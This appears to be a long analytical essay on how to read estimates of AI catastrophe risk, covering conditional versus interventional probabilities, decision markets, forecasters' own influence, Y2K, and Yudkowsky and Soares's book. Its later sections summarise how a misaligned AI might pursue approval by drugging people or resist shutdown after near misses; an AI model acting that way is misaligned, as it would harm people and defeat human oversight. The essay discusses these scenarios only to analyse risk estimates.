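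The essay's real-world evidence is weak, as the essay partly admits. Employees at Ford once bet on whether customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them, and they were too optimistic about the features that traded at low prices. They may have reasoned that Ford would only test a feature with hidden merits. But some of those features never reached customers, which could have distorted the results.

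### Deciding at random

Doctors avoid this kind of confusion by choosing at random which patients get a treatment, so that receiving it reveals nothing about how ill someone is. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests doing something similar with markets by randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes they would otherwise have adopted, because randomly leaving things alone is cheaper than randomly changing them.

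It matters a great deal which bets count. In the pause example, 5% of the 1,400 pauses is 70, made up of 60 in hard worlds and 10 in easy ones. Cancelling them would add 70 futures to the 2,600 that never had a pause, and the risk in that whole group would rise only from 18.8% to 19.5%. The pause would still look harmful. If the no-pause bets counted only when chance had cancelled the pause, the risk would be

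(60 × 50% + 10 × 5%) ÷ 70 ≈ 43.6%,

exactly twice the 21.8% in the futures where the pause goes ahead. Both figures now describe worlds in which governments wanted a pause, so the comparison is fair. It shows the pause's effect in those worlds, though, and not in the average world.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a 2025 reply to Dynomight, recommends a stricter version. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it reveals.) The organiser cancels all the bets 99.9% of the time and can then use the prices to choose the action. The other 0.1% of the time, the bets stand and the organiser chooses the action at random. Traders can make money only when the choice reveals nothing, so in the pause example they should price the risk at 13.75% with a pause and 27.5% without.

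Traders won't do much research for a 1 in 1,000 chance of being paid, so the organiser has to offer much larger rewards in those rare cases. According to the reply, promising a 0.1% chance of $10 million should cost little more than its average value of $10,000. Commenters doubted that anyone would tie up so much money so cheaply.

Manipulation is a more serious worry. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a contractor who bids up the market's forecast for his own proposal. If 1% of cases are decided at random and officials follow the prices in about 80% of the rest, he wins the contract through the market in 79.2% of cases and risks his money in 0.5%.

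The scheme fails for an AI pause because, as one commenter noted, it works only for decisions by people who agree to take part, and no government is likely to use a lottery to decide whether to halt a major industry. Redesigning the payments can't replace the lottery. Dynomight proved that no payment rule gets traders to reveal their true beliefs if the organiser refunds bets when the price is too low, because two traders who disagree only about the refunded cases would make the same bids.

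### Asking about the state of the problem first

Forecasters can get closer to the interventional figure without randomising anything by estimating the risk separately for each state the problem might be in just before the decision. In the example, they would give 25% and 50% if the problem is hard, and 2.5% and 5% if it is easy. Today's chance that the problem is hard is 50%, so the first figures in each pair average to 13.75% and the second figures to 27.5%.

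Nobody can look up whether the problem is hard, so a real question has to use something people can observe, such as whether AI agents have caused more than $1 billion in damage by the day before the vote. That captures only part of what a pause would reveal, because two worlds with the same damage could still differ in what officials had learned in private.

The state also has to be one the pause couldn't have affected. If forecasters compare worlds with the same number of AI accidents in the year after the vote, their comparison leaves out any benefit the pause had by preventing accidents.

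### Wordings for each reading

Waldmann and Hagmayer, in *Seeing Versus Doing* (2005), found that people can tell the two questions apart. In four experiments, participants learned how a system worked purely by watching it, and then made different predictions depending on whether they thought an event in it had merely been observed or somebody had deliberately caused it. AI policy is much more complicated than a laboratory task, so the wording needs to be explicit. For the conditional probability, a survey could ask:

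> Suppose you learn that in 2028 governments began a two-year pause on training the most advanced AI. How likely would you then think an AI takeover is by 2100? Take into account anything the pause suggests about how dangerous AI has turned out to be.

For the interventional probability, it could ask:

> Suppose governments begin a two-year pause on training the most advanced AI in 2028 because of a political accident unrelated to AI's dangers. Your beliefs about how hard it is to make AI safe stay as they are today. How likely is an AI takeover by 2100, counting all the effects of the pause, including how companies and other countries react?

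Each question needs to be paired with one about a world without the pause. The interventional question must also describe the pause in some detail, because a law that passes by accident might be easier to evade or repeal than one that follows a disaster. The documentation for FutureSearch's *Decision* recommends stating when the action happens, whether it is public and how others respond.

FutureSearch gives its AI forecaster similar instructions, telling it to imagine advising someone about to make a decision. The company says this works when one person is deciding soon, supplies the context and can't easily reverse the choice. A pause that Congress must approve and could later repeal doesn't meet these conditions, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own example. The evidence that the method works elsewhere is mostly the company's reading of the AI's explanations. *World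 modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (2026) says its author knew of nobody who had ever measured the accuracy of conditional forecasts. Interventional forecasts are even harder to check.

A respondent's reasons are the clearest sign that she has answered the wrong question. If the question was what a pause would do and she writes that "something terrible must have happened first", she has given a conditional probability. If the question was what she would believe on learning of a pause and she mentions only the extra time for safety research, she has probably given an interventional one. A follow-up question can settle it: "In the world you were picturing, how likely is it that the problem is hard?" Someone with the beliefs in the example would say 50% if she was thinking about the effect of a pause, and 86% if she was treating the pause as evidence.

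When respondents don't say whether their risk figures are conditional or interventional, arithmetic can help. Conditional risks with and without a pause, weighted by the chance of each, must average to the respondent's overall probability. If a respondent gives a 35% chance of a pause, a risk of 13.75% with a pause and 27.5% without one, and an overall risk of 19.9%, her figures fail this test because the two risks average 22.7%. She may have made a mistake, but more likely her two risks are interventional. If her numbers were rounder, rounding could explain a gap this small.

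## Counting the estimator's own efforts and influence

A forecaster can usually treat a response as what other people will or won't do. A safety researcher, government official or head of an AI company can't always do this, because some of the responses she has to count are her own.

Suppose the head of an AI company is deciding whether to fund a large safety programme. She thinks the risk of an AI takeover is 20% if she funds it and 30% if she doesn't, and people who know her well think there is an 80% chance that she will. (A single programme would rarely change the risk this much, but a large difference makes the example easier to follow.) Assume her decision is no evidence of how hard the problem is, so the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal. She could report the risk in three ways.

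| How she treats her own programme | What she reports |
|---|---|
| Predicts it and includes it | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22% |
| Sets it to zero | 30% |
| Gives one figure for each course open to her | 20% with the programme, 30% without it |

Only the 22% is a forecast. She would weight a rival company's programme by how likely it was, and a government planning for the 2030s has no reason to treat hers differently. But she may misjudge whether she will fund it and how well it would work, and she has a motive to defend her company. Readers who see only the 22% also can't tell that it depends on something she hasn't done yet.

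If an estimator leaves out her own work, she won't be tempted to overrate it. Shah similarly left out further work by his own community. However, she has to specify what would happen instead. If a researcher resigns, her employer will probably hire someone else, so the world loses only the difference between their contributions. If a company head cancels a safety programme, she might return the money to shareholders or spend it on making the models more capable, which would be more dangerous.

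Separate figures are the most useful to her while she is deciding, because they show how much depends on the decision. They also let readers use their own estimate of how likely she is to fund the programme. Someone who puts that at only 30% gets 27% instead of 22%. But the separate figures alone don't show what she expects to happen.

### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is in a similar position to hers. At an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. In the remarks that Axios reported, he did not say whether he had accounted for his own company's work in that estimate.

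Amodei's 25% may be a forecast of the risk that remains after everything he expects Anthropic to do, or it may leave Anthropic out and be the risk that the company is trying to reduce. People also disagree about which of these figures would be higher. Amodei presumably thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in it, so he would expect a higher figure without the company. Some critics who think Anthropic makes things worse by speeding up the race would expect a lower one.

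In a 2023 podcast interview he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, a range that covered misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself. That clarifies what he means by "badly", but not whose efforts he counts, so the baseline of his 25% is unknown, though it's probably a forecast.

### Predicting one's own choice

Anyone who hears all three of the fictional company head's figures can work out how likely she thinks she is to fund the programme:

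(30% − 22%) ÷ (30% − 20%) = 80%.

Her forecast therefore commits her to a probability for her own decision. Some philosophers think she shouldn't assign any probability to the options she is choosing between while she is still making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in the 1970s, and Isaac Levi defended it against later critics in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). A weaker version of the thesis allows her to assign these probabilities as long as she isn't certain of what she will choose.

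One of Spohn's arguments starts from the idea that people's probabilities show in the bets they will accept. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs it with roughly this example. Someone would rather stay at home than go to a party, and the preference is worth $4 to her. A bet that she will go costs $10 and pays $15. Winning it would gain her $5, so she buys the bet and goes. Another bet costs $4 and pays $6. The odds are the same, but she would gain only $2, so she turns it down and stays at home. Her decision depends on how much she can gain and not on the odds, so the odds can't measure how likely she thinks she is to go.

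Levi's own argument also uses bets. Suppose someone would rather stay at home than go to a party, and can choose her evening and her bet together. She should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $1 if she stays, because she can make sure she wins. If that price measures her probability, she is already certain that she will stay, and going to the party is no longer a real possibility for her. The same would be true of every inferior option, so principles of rational choice, which are supposed to rule out bad options, would have nothing left to rule out.

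Spohn also argued, more simply, that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is, so its probability plays no part in the decision. Levi agrees. He calls the probabilities a person assigns to her own acts "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation and says she must not use them to work out how good her options are, though he does not claim that she contradicts herself by assigning them.

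The critics accept that bets on one's own acts behave strangely, but they attribute this to the bets rather than to the underlying probabilities. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can imagine still being awake at 5 a.m. He had a perfectly good probability before the offer. Rabinowicz also concludes that bets stop measuring beliefs when the offer of a bet changes what the person will do.

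Hájek also thinks that Levi credits people with too much certainty. A rational person can doubt that she will act rationally. She may need time to work out which option is best, and until then the inferior ones remain possible. Rabinowicz suggests that the probabilities do have a use, because they can help someone decide what to think about. An option that looks unattractive and she will almost certainly reject deserves less of her time.

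The philosopher James Joyce, another critic of the thesis, argues the opposite, that people can't decide anything without forming beliefs about what they will decide. As the company head sees more reasons to fund the programme, she becomes more confident that she will fund it, and once she is certain, she has decided. These beliefs are unusual because holding them makes them true. Joyce still agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and he allows people who are deliberating to ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that much of the dispute is about whether to call a half-formed intention a belief.

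That seems right as far as her decision goes. Both sides would tell the company head to compare 20% with 30%, weigh the difference against the cost, and ignore the fact that people expect her to say yes.

They still disagree about whether she can publish the 22%. Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis has to cover both the choice and everything whose probability depends on it, since otherwise she could recover the forbidden number with the sum above. In Hájek's example, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't have a probability that she will worry while he is choosing. By the same reasoning, the company head would have no probability of an AI takeover until she had settled her budget.

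This result is strange, and it is a good reason to side with the critics, but it has little practical effect for most people. If a junior researcher thinks the risk is 20.00% if she takes a job and 20.01% if she doesn't, she can report 20% without predicting whether she will take it. Only someone whose choice would change the rounded figure has to take a position.

### Other people's acts, and one's own later ones

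Even the strong thesis applies only to the options a person is currently choosing between. The company head's colleagues can put an 80% chance on her funding the programme, and she can put probabilities on what her rivals and the government will do. If she can't or won't predict her own choice, she could use her colleagues' number in her forecast and say so.

It is less clear whether she can predict her own later choices. Levi let people predict these as they would other people's, and Joyce also limits his exemption from the evidence to the decision at hand. Liu and Price quote the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1929 allowed that someone can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by treating their future self as somebody else. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn seems to have considered extending the thesis to later acts. Even without that extension, the thesis covers a later act that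 depends on the present choice. If the company head can cut the programme in 2029 only if she funds it now, she can't yet have an overall probability of cutting it, though she can still ask how likely she would be to cut it if she had funded it.

She should ask that question, because the answer may change what she does now. If she expects to cut the programme as soon as a rival gets ahead, she could pay for all of it in advance, or give the money to an independent institute that can spend it even if she changes her mind. If she ignored the possibility of cutting the programme because she intends to stick with it, both her plan and her forecast would be worse.

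The opposite danger is treating one's own work as something that will happen regardless of what one decides. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) separates being certain about an outcome from being unable to affect it. Someone whose genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and who can't influence it, is uncertain but has nothing to decide. Someone who is sure she will adopt a child, because a best friend who knows her well has told her so, still has to make the decision, and she will make it by thinking about the child and not about her friend's track record. Likewise, a researcher who reads that the risk is only 20% and concludes that she can safely stop working has forgotten that the 20% estimate was based on her carrying on.

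### When contributions overlap

Each person in a field can estimate how much the risk would change without her own work. Adding up these estimates can badly misstate the value of the field as a whole, for example when there are two safeguards and either is enough by itself.

| Safeguards in place | Risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| A only | 10% |
| B only | 10% |
| Both | 10% |

With both safeguards in place, removing either one alone doesn't change the risk, so each team can truthfully report that the risk would be the same without its safeguard. But removing both adds 20 percentage points, so the risk would triple if both teams quit because of these reports.

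The opposite can happen too. If the risk is 10% with both safeguards in place and 30% otherwise, removing either one adds 20 points. Each team could then claim 20 points of risk reduction, 40 in total, although together they have lowered the risk by only 20.

Real safeguards sometimes fail, so a backup is seldom worthless. If A and B each work 90% of the time, independently of each other, the risk is 30% with neither, 12% with one and 10.2% with both. Removing one adds 1.8 percentage points and removing both adds 19.8, so a single team's contribution still looks small next to what the two achieve together.

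To divide the credit, people can average what each safeguard contributes over every possible order of adding them. In the original table, whichever safeguard comes first removes 20 points and the other removes nothing, so each gets credit for 10. This is a reasonable way to split a prize, but it doesn't predict the effect of A's team quitting tomorrow, which would still be zero.

Because different people's work can overlap, figures like Shah's need careful reading. His still counts the work of researchers outside the AI safety field, so it can't show what would happen if they stopped as well. Each of fifty safety teams might be dispensable even if the field as a whole is not. Someone who leaves her own work out of an estimate should therefore say whether she assumes that everyone else carries on as before, that someone replaces her, or that others doing similar work also stop.

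### When the forecast changes the outcome

An estimator can also affect the risk by publishing an estimate of it. If a prominent scientist says there is a 40% chance of catastrophe, governments may act, and the risk may then be lower than 40%. If she publishes the lower figure instead, governments may do less, and the risk may then be higher than she said. It can therefore seem that no public forecast could be right.

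Two 1954 papers showed that this doesn't follow. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Both showed that under fairly general conditions there is at least one forecast that comes true after people have reacted to it.

For a single probability, a graph shows the reason. Put the announced risk along the bottom and the actual risk up the side, with a diagonal line marking the points where the two are equal. The actual risk must be on or above the diagonal when the forecaster announces 0%, and on or below it when she announces 100%, because no risk can fall outside that range. If people's reactions change smoothly with the announcement, the curve of actual risk has no gaps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The proof uses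 Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to forecasts of several things at once.

Suppose the actual risk is 40% minus whatever the forecaster announces. If she announces 10%, it is 30%, and if she announces 30%, it is 10%. The only forecast that comes true is the solution to

p = 40% − p,

which is 20%.

If people's response is not smooth, there may be no correct figure to announce. Suppose people act only if the announced figure is 30% or more, and that acting cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Any announcement below 30% leaves the risk at 40%, and any announcement of 30% or above cuts it to 10%, so no announced figure can be correct. If the chance that people act instead rose steadily from 0% at an announced figure of 29% to 100% at 31%, there would be a correct figure, about 29.7%, but to find it the forecaster would have to know how her audience responds to differences of a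 fraction of a percentage point.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct alternative.

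Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", which comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it. They show that repeatedly refitting a model to new data leads to a stable one if people's reactions are weak enough.

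The 40% example shows why the strength of the reaction matters. If a forecaster announces 10%, the risk becomes 30%, and if she then announces 30%, it returns to 10%, so her forecast alternates between the two forever. If people reacted half as strongly, so that the risk was 40% minus half the announced figure, a forecast starting at 40% would move to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, getting closer each time to the correct 26.7%.

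The more recent *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reports that accurate prediction is always possible, however people react. This doesn't solve the problem in the threshold example, because accuracy in that paper can mean being right on average over many cases. With many similar cases, a forecaster could announce just under 30% in two-thirds of them and exactly 30% in the rest. The risk would be 40% in the first group and 10% in the second, which averages 30%. Someone forecasting a single catastrophe has no other cases to average over.

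Publishing an accurate forecast can lead to a worse outcome than publishing a false one. If the risk of catastrophe is 40% minus the announced figure, announcing 20% is accurate but leaves a 20% risk, while falsely announcing 40% would remove the risk. But people who found out that a forecaster had exaggerated would stop reacting to her forecasts, and to other forecasters' too.

She can avoid most of this by publishing separate figures. "40% if nobody acts and 10% if people do" is correct whether or not anyone listens, and it gives people a better reason to act than either number alone. Her all-things-considered figure still has the problem, because it has to include the effect of publishing it. But for nearly everyone who estimates the risk from AI, that effect must be tiny compared with how rough the estimate is, though it would matter more for a head of government.

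### A warning that people heeded

The oldest example of a self-defeating forecast may be the prophet Jonah's. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) describes how Jonah predicted the destruction of Nineveh. Its people then repented and the city survived, so his forecast would have counted as wrong.

The year-2000 computer problem is a modern case with better records. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems, and common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

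Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the repair work had been unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared far less than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses had done almost nothing, yet they had few serious problems. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, those who did less repair work should have had more trouble.

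But engineers had found real faults. They could set the clock forward on a test system and watch it fail. A few faults went unfixed, and their effects showed what the others might have done. In the last days of 1999, thousands of British shops found that their card machines had stopped working, because the software looked several days ahead, into 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The US Senate committee that had followed the preparations called its final report *Crisis Averted*.

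The comparison between countries is also weaker evidence than it looks. Those that spent the most generally relied the most on computers and had the most old software, so they were at greater risk. Countries that started late could install products that suppliers had already repaired for American customers, and could learn from others which systems mattered. Both sides may be partly right. The repairs to large banking and payment systems were probably needed, while some organisations paid to check equipment that would have been fine, or that they could have fixed cheaply after it broke.

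A quiet New Year's Day therefore can't show whether the warnings were good forecasts. Because people did make repairs, the day didn't test the forecast "there is a 50% chance of serious disruption if nobody repairs anything." People could check the forecast "there is a 5% chance of serious disruption, given the repairs I expect," and it looks better after a quiet day.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe will find it harder than the engineers did to defend a warning that people acted on. The engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system, but nobody can run a copy of the world in which the warning was ignored. Forecasters can publish separate estimates of the risk with and without a response before anyone knows what people will do, but years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a wide range of values for both.

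## Matching the baseline to the argument

Even when a forecaster publishes the risk both with and without a response, people can put the wrong number into an argument. Suppose the US Congress is considering a law that would make AI companies pass independent safety tests, and the law has a 90% chance of passing. The risk of catastrophe is 28% without it and 8% with it. (Both are interventional probabilities, so the gap between them is the law's own effect.) The all-things-considered probability is

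0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10%.

The law would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, from 28% to 8%. The overall risk is only 10% because the law will probably pass. An opponent of the law is therefore wrong to argue that it can remove at most 10 points. He is treating most of the law's benefit as evidence that the benefit is small, and if he persuades Congress to reject the law, the risk will be 28%. A hospital would make the same mistake if it gave up hand-washing because few of its patients caught infections.

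His reasoning would be sound for a measure that nobody expects. If a second law has no chance of passing as things stand, the 10% includes none of its benefit, and the law can't remove more risk than there is. In general, the most that a measure can remove is

overall risk ÷ chance that the measure does not happen.

If the overall risk is 10%, the limit is 10 percentage points for a measure with no chance of happening and 20 points for one with an even chance. For a measure that is 90% likely, the limit is 100 points, which excludes no possible value.

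The 20 points are the right figure for a legislator deciding whether the law is worth having, but not for everyone making a decision about it.

| What changes | Overall risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law instead of rejecting it | 8% instead of 28% | 20 points |
| A campaign raises the law's chances from 90% to 95% | 9% instead of 10% | 1 point |
| Opponents cut its chances from 90% to 50% | 18% instead of 10% | 8 points |

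Supporters could lower the risk of catastrophe by only another 2 percentage points if they made the law certain to pass, while opponents could raise it by 18 if they defeated the law. A donor might reasonably think the law is excellent but decide that its campaign doesn't need her money unless opponents start to organise.

### Five arguments and their figures

| What the argument is about | The figure it needs |
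|---|---|
| Adopting a measure | Risk without it minus risk with it, with other responses as expected |
| A donation or a career | The same difference, for one more contribution |
| A developer's decision to proceed | Risk if it proceeds, compared with risk if it does not |
| Personal planning | All-things-considered probability |
| A public warning | Business-as-usual probability, with its condition stated |

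Someone judging a measure can easily hold everyone else's efforts fixed by accident. Suppose the risk would be 40% if nobody made any further effort, and other expected responses bring it down to the 28% in the example. Subtracting 8% from 40% would attribute a 32-point reduction to the law, although 12 of those points come from other people's work. "As expected" also includes how others would react to the law. If other countries would copy it, or if companies would use it as an excuse to drop their own precautions, the 8% should include those effects.

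Arguments about donations and careers can lead to the opposite of the error the law's opponent made. Imagine a charity that trains government inspectors of AI companies. The risk is 40% if nobody does anything more, 12% if everyone except the charity does what the forecaster expects, and 11% if the charity does its work as well. Its director tells donors that the risk is 40% if we fail to act and 11% with the project. Both numbers are correct, but the comparison credits the charity with reducing the risk by 29 percentage points when it reduces it by 1. The error is easy to make because "we" can mean either humanity or the charity, and the risk is 40% only if humanity fails to act.

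She can make the same mistake more subtly with a fraction. The project removes a twelfth of the 12% risk that others leave behind, or 1 percentage point. If she instead applies the fraction to the business-as-usual figure of 40%, she gets 3.3 points, which more than triples the project's apparent value.

Even the 1 point belongs to the whole project. Contributions can overlap, so a donor has to ask what her own money would change.

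Some survey questions get closer than p(doom) to what a funder wants to know. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk two questions, which the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces. One was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research. The answer excludes catastrophes that no amount of research would have prevented, so it puts an upper limit on what extra research could achieve, though it doesn't show how much one more researcher would add.

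A developer deciding whether to train a more powerful model has to consider what its rivals would do if it stopped. Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if it goes ahead and 17% if it stops, because a less careful rival would take the lead. Those estimates favour going ahead. But the rival may have made the same calculation, believing that it is the more careful company, and they can't both be right. If both stopped, the risk might be 5%. Neither will notice that possibility while it considers only its own choice, so each should also estimate the risk if it offered to stop on condition that the other did.

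The comparison also doesn't settle whether a company may impose a 15% risk on people who never agreed to it. Pointing to the 17% doesn't answer someone who objects to the imposed risk, since a government might be able to stop both companies.

Someone deciding how much to save for retirement needs the all-things-considered probability, because she is preparing for what will actually happen. In the example of the law, she should plan for a 10% risk. Planning for 28% would assume that Congress will reject the law. A peer-adjusted estimate usually suits her better than an independent impression, since she wants the most accurate forecast and isn't trying to contribute to a debate. She should also check which event and date the estimate covers. A figure for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 includes futures in which she is retired for decades before the catastrophe.

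A public warning that "the risk is 28% if Congress rejects this law" gives people a reason to act that "the risk is 10%" mostly hides. But if the speaker or a headline writer drops the "if", the warning becomes a false forecast. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that developers won't use present techniques when the time comes, so the first number could drastically overstate the danger, and that people would constantly confuse it with what will happen on the current path.

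That is a good reason to also state how likely the condition is. "The risk is 28% if Congress rejects this law, and there is a 10% chance that it will" is still short enough for a speech.

### What *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding much like today's. They don't say that no superintelligence could ever be safe. They also don't ask humanity to wait for a mathematical proof of safety, which they think is probably impossible even in principle, as they explain on the book's website in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*.

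AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* sets out the main argument for the conditional. Developers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they have to train it by an outward measure, such as whether people approve of its answers. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that it can get the most approval by drugging people. Or training might leave it with a strange preference that it can best satisfy with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

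To get an overall probability of catastrophe, anyone who accepts this still needs to estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in this way. Suppose there is a 95% chance that building it would kill everyone (an illustrative number, not the authors').

| Chance that anyone builds it | Chance that everyone dies as a result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |

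A reader could therefore agree with the whole book and still put the overall risk below 10%, if she were confident that governments will ban superintelligence and enforce the ban. The book's conditional claim implies more about what to do than the overall probability does. If building superintelligence is almost certainly fatal, reducing the chance that anyone builds it by one percentage point reduces the risk by nearly one point. Safety research helps only if it improves the methods so much that the book's condition no longer applies.

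Yudkowsky dislikes giving an overall probability of doom. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he argued that "you want action-conditional doom", and that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how things work. He suggested instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

His question does separate someone who thinks a few safety standards would be enough from someone who thinks only a worldwide halt would do. But one commenter asked whose policy it meant, since a treaty and a rule for American regulators are very different. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and couldn't tell whether "prevent" meant reducing it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. The question also leaves out partial measures. A law that cuts the risk from 28% to 8% does not prevent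 extinction, but it would be well worth passing. Comparing measures requires probabilities of a bad outcome given both the facts about misalignment and the strategy for reducing the risk, and a third commenter said most of the useful numbers were of this kind.

Soares has nonetheless made a claim that sounds like an overall forecast. According to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), he says it is a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. This goes further than the book's title, because it also implies that somebody will probably build dangerous AI before the mid-2040s.

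In his April 2022 post *Death with Dignity*, Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" and wrote, as Lawfare recounts, that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The first half of that statement could be about how hard the problem is, but the second is a prediction about how people will respond.

When a reader later suggested that this post had encouraged the fashion for p(doom), Yudkowsky replied that it was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling the odds is the same gain wherever they start. Doubling the odds of survival raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% if the odds start at 1 to 99, and from 50% to about 67% if they start at 1 to 1. He is right that people can work for such changes without agreeing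 on the starting odds. But a donor who wants to compare the gain with other uses of her money needs an overall probability to tell whether it is about 1 percentage point or 17.

The authors don't treat the outcome as settled either. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, another page on the book's website, describes their early conversations with officials in Washington as promising and adds that far more officials, in the United States and elsewhere, would have to get involved.

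### How critics answer the conditional

A critic who says "my p(doom) is only 3%" hasn't yet disagreed with the book, since she may just expect people to stop in time. To answer the book's argument, she has to say what she thinks will happen if they don't stop.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do address the conditional in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the co-author of Barnett and Scher.) They write that a reader would expect a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence that building superintelligence kills everyone, and that it isn't. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and say in its opening lines that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. This gives them an interest in the answer, but it doesn't make them wrong about the evidence.

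Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* takes almost the reverse position. It leaves open whether everyone would die, because so many experts disagree, but it is less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the world will hold off building superintelligence until someone can make it safe.

One blogger who reviewed the book gave enough numbers to show where he and the authors differ. He put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed.

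| What has to happen | His probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods leave them catastrophically misaligned | 30% |
| Better alignment methods don't solve the problem | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

It would be a mistake to set his 2.6% against the near-certainty in the book's title. His third and fourth rows are responses, and the first is the chance that the book's condition comes true. Without those three rows, his numbers give

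0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

as the risk if somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods and nobody reacts to the warning signs. (This is a rough reconstruction, because he gave the 80% for a world where no near miss had led to a shutdown.) So he and the authors do disagree about the conditional, but the disagreement is between about 1 in 4 and almost certain, not between 1 in 40 and almost certain. The rest of the gap comes from his confidence in better methods and timely shutdowns, which together remove 88% of the risk.

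Most of the remaining disagreement is about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. The reviewer replied that evolution was not an attempt to make humans care about having children in unfamiliar conditions, whereas developers deliberately train AI to behave well in many different situations. News about governments might change both sides' overall estimates, but it would not help settle this disagreement.

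On these numbers, the reviewer puts the risk at 24% if the world makes no further effort, more than double the 9.5% overall risk estimated by the imaginary reader who accepts the book and expects a ban. That reader's overall estimate is only a few points above the reviewer's, even though the reader fears superintelligence more.

### When "default" and 10% conflict

The same difference in baselines can make consistent beliefs look contradictory. Two people who started a forum discussion about preparing for very rapid AI progress wrote that there are reasonable arguments for expecting AI takeover as the "default" outcome without concerted efforts to prevent it. A commenter agreed that takeover was the default, objected to estimates near 10%, and asked what was supposed to happen in the other 90% of cases.

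One of the two replied that he took "default" to mean likely if nobody responds specifically to the danger, not necessarily likely overall, much as Barnett and Scher call a trajectory the default even though they expect governments to leave it. He conceded that the word usually also suggests an outcome at least plausible overall.

The reply removes the contradiction only for someone who is optimistic enough about the response. Her overall probability can't be lower than

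chance of no adequate response × risk without one.

If "default" means that takeover is at least 50% likely without concerted effort, then someone who calls takeover the default and puts its overall probability at 10% must be at least 80% confident that the effort will happen, even if it would remove the risk entirely. If the effort would leave a 5% risk, she must be about 89% confident. If she thinks the effort is only 50% likely, her 10% figure contradicts her other views, which imply an overall probability of at least 25%.

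The two statements also contradict each other if they use the same baseline. Nobody can consistently believe that, without concerted effort, takeover is both more likely than not and 10% likely.

The commenter's own figure was about 90%, because they doubted that anyone can align superintelligence even in principle and so thought the only response that could work is not building it. For someone with those beliefs, 10% would make no sense unless a ban were very likely. But this shows that the commenter disagrees with the people who say 10%, not that those people are inconsistent.

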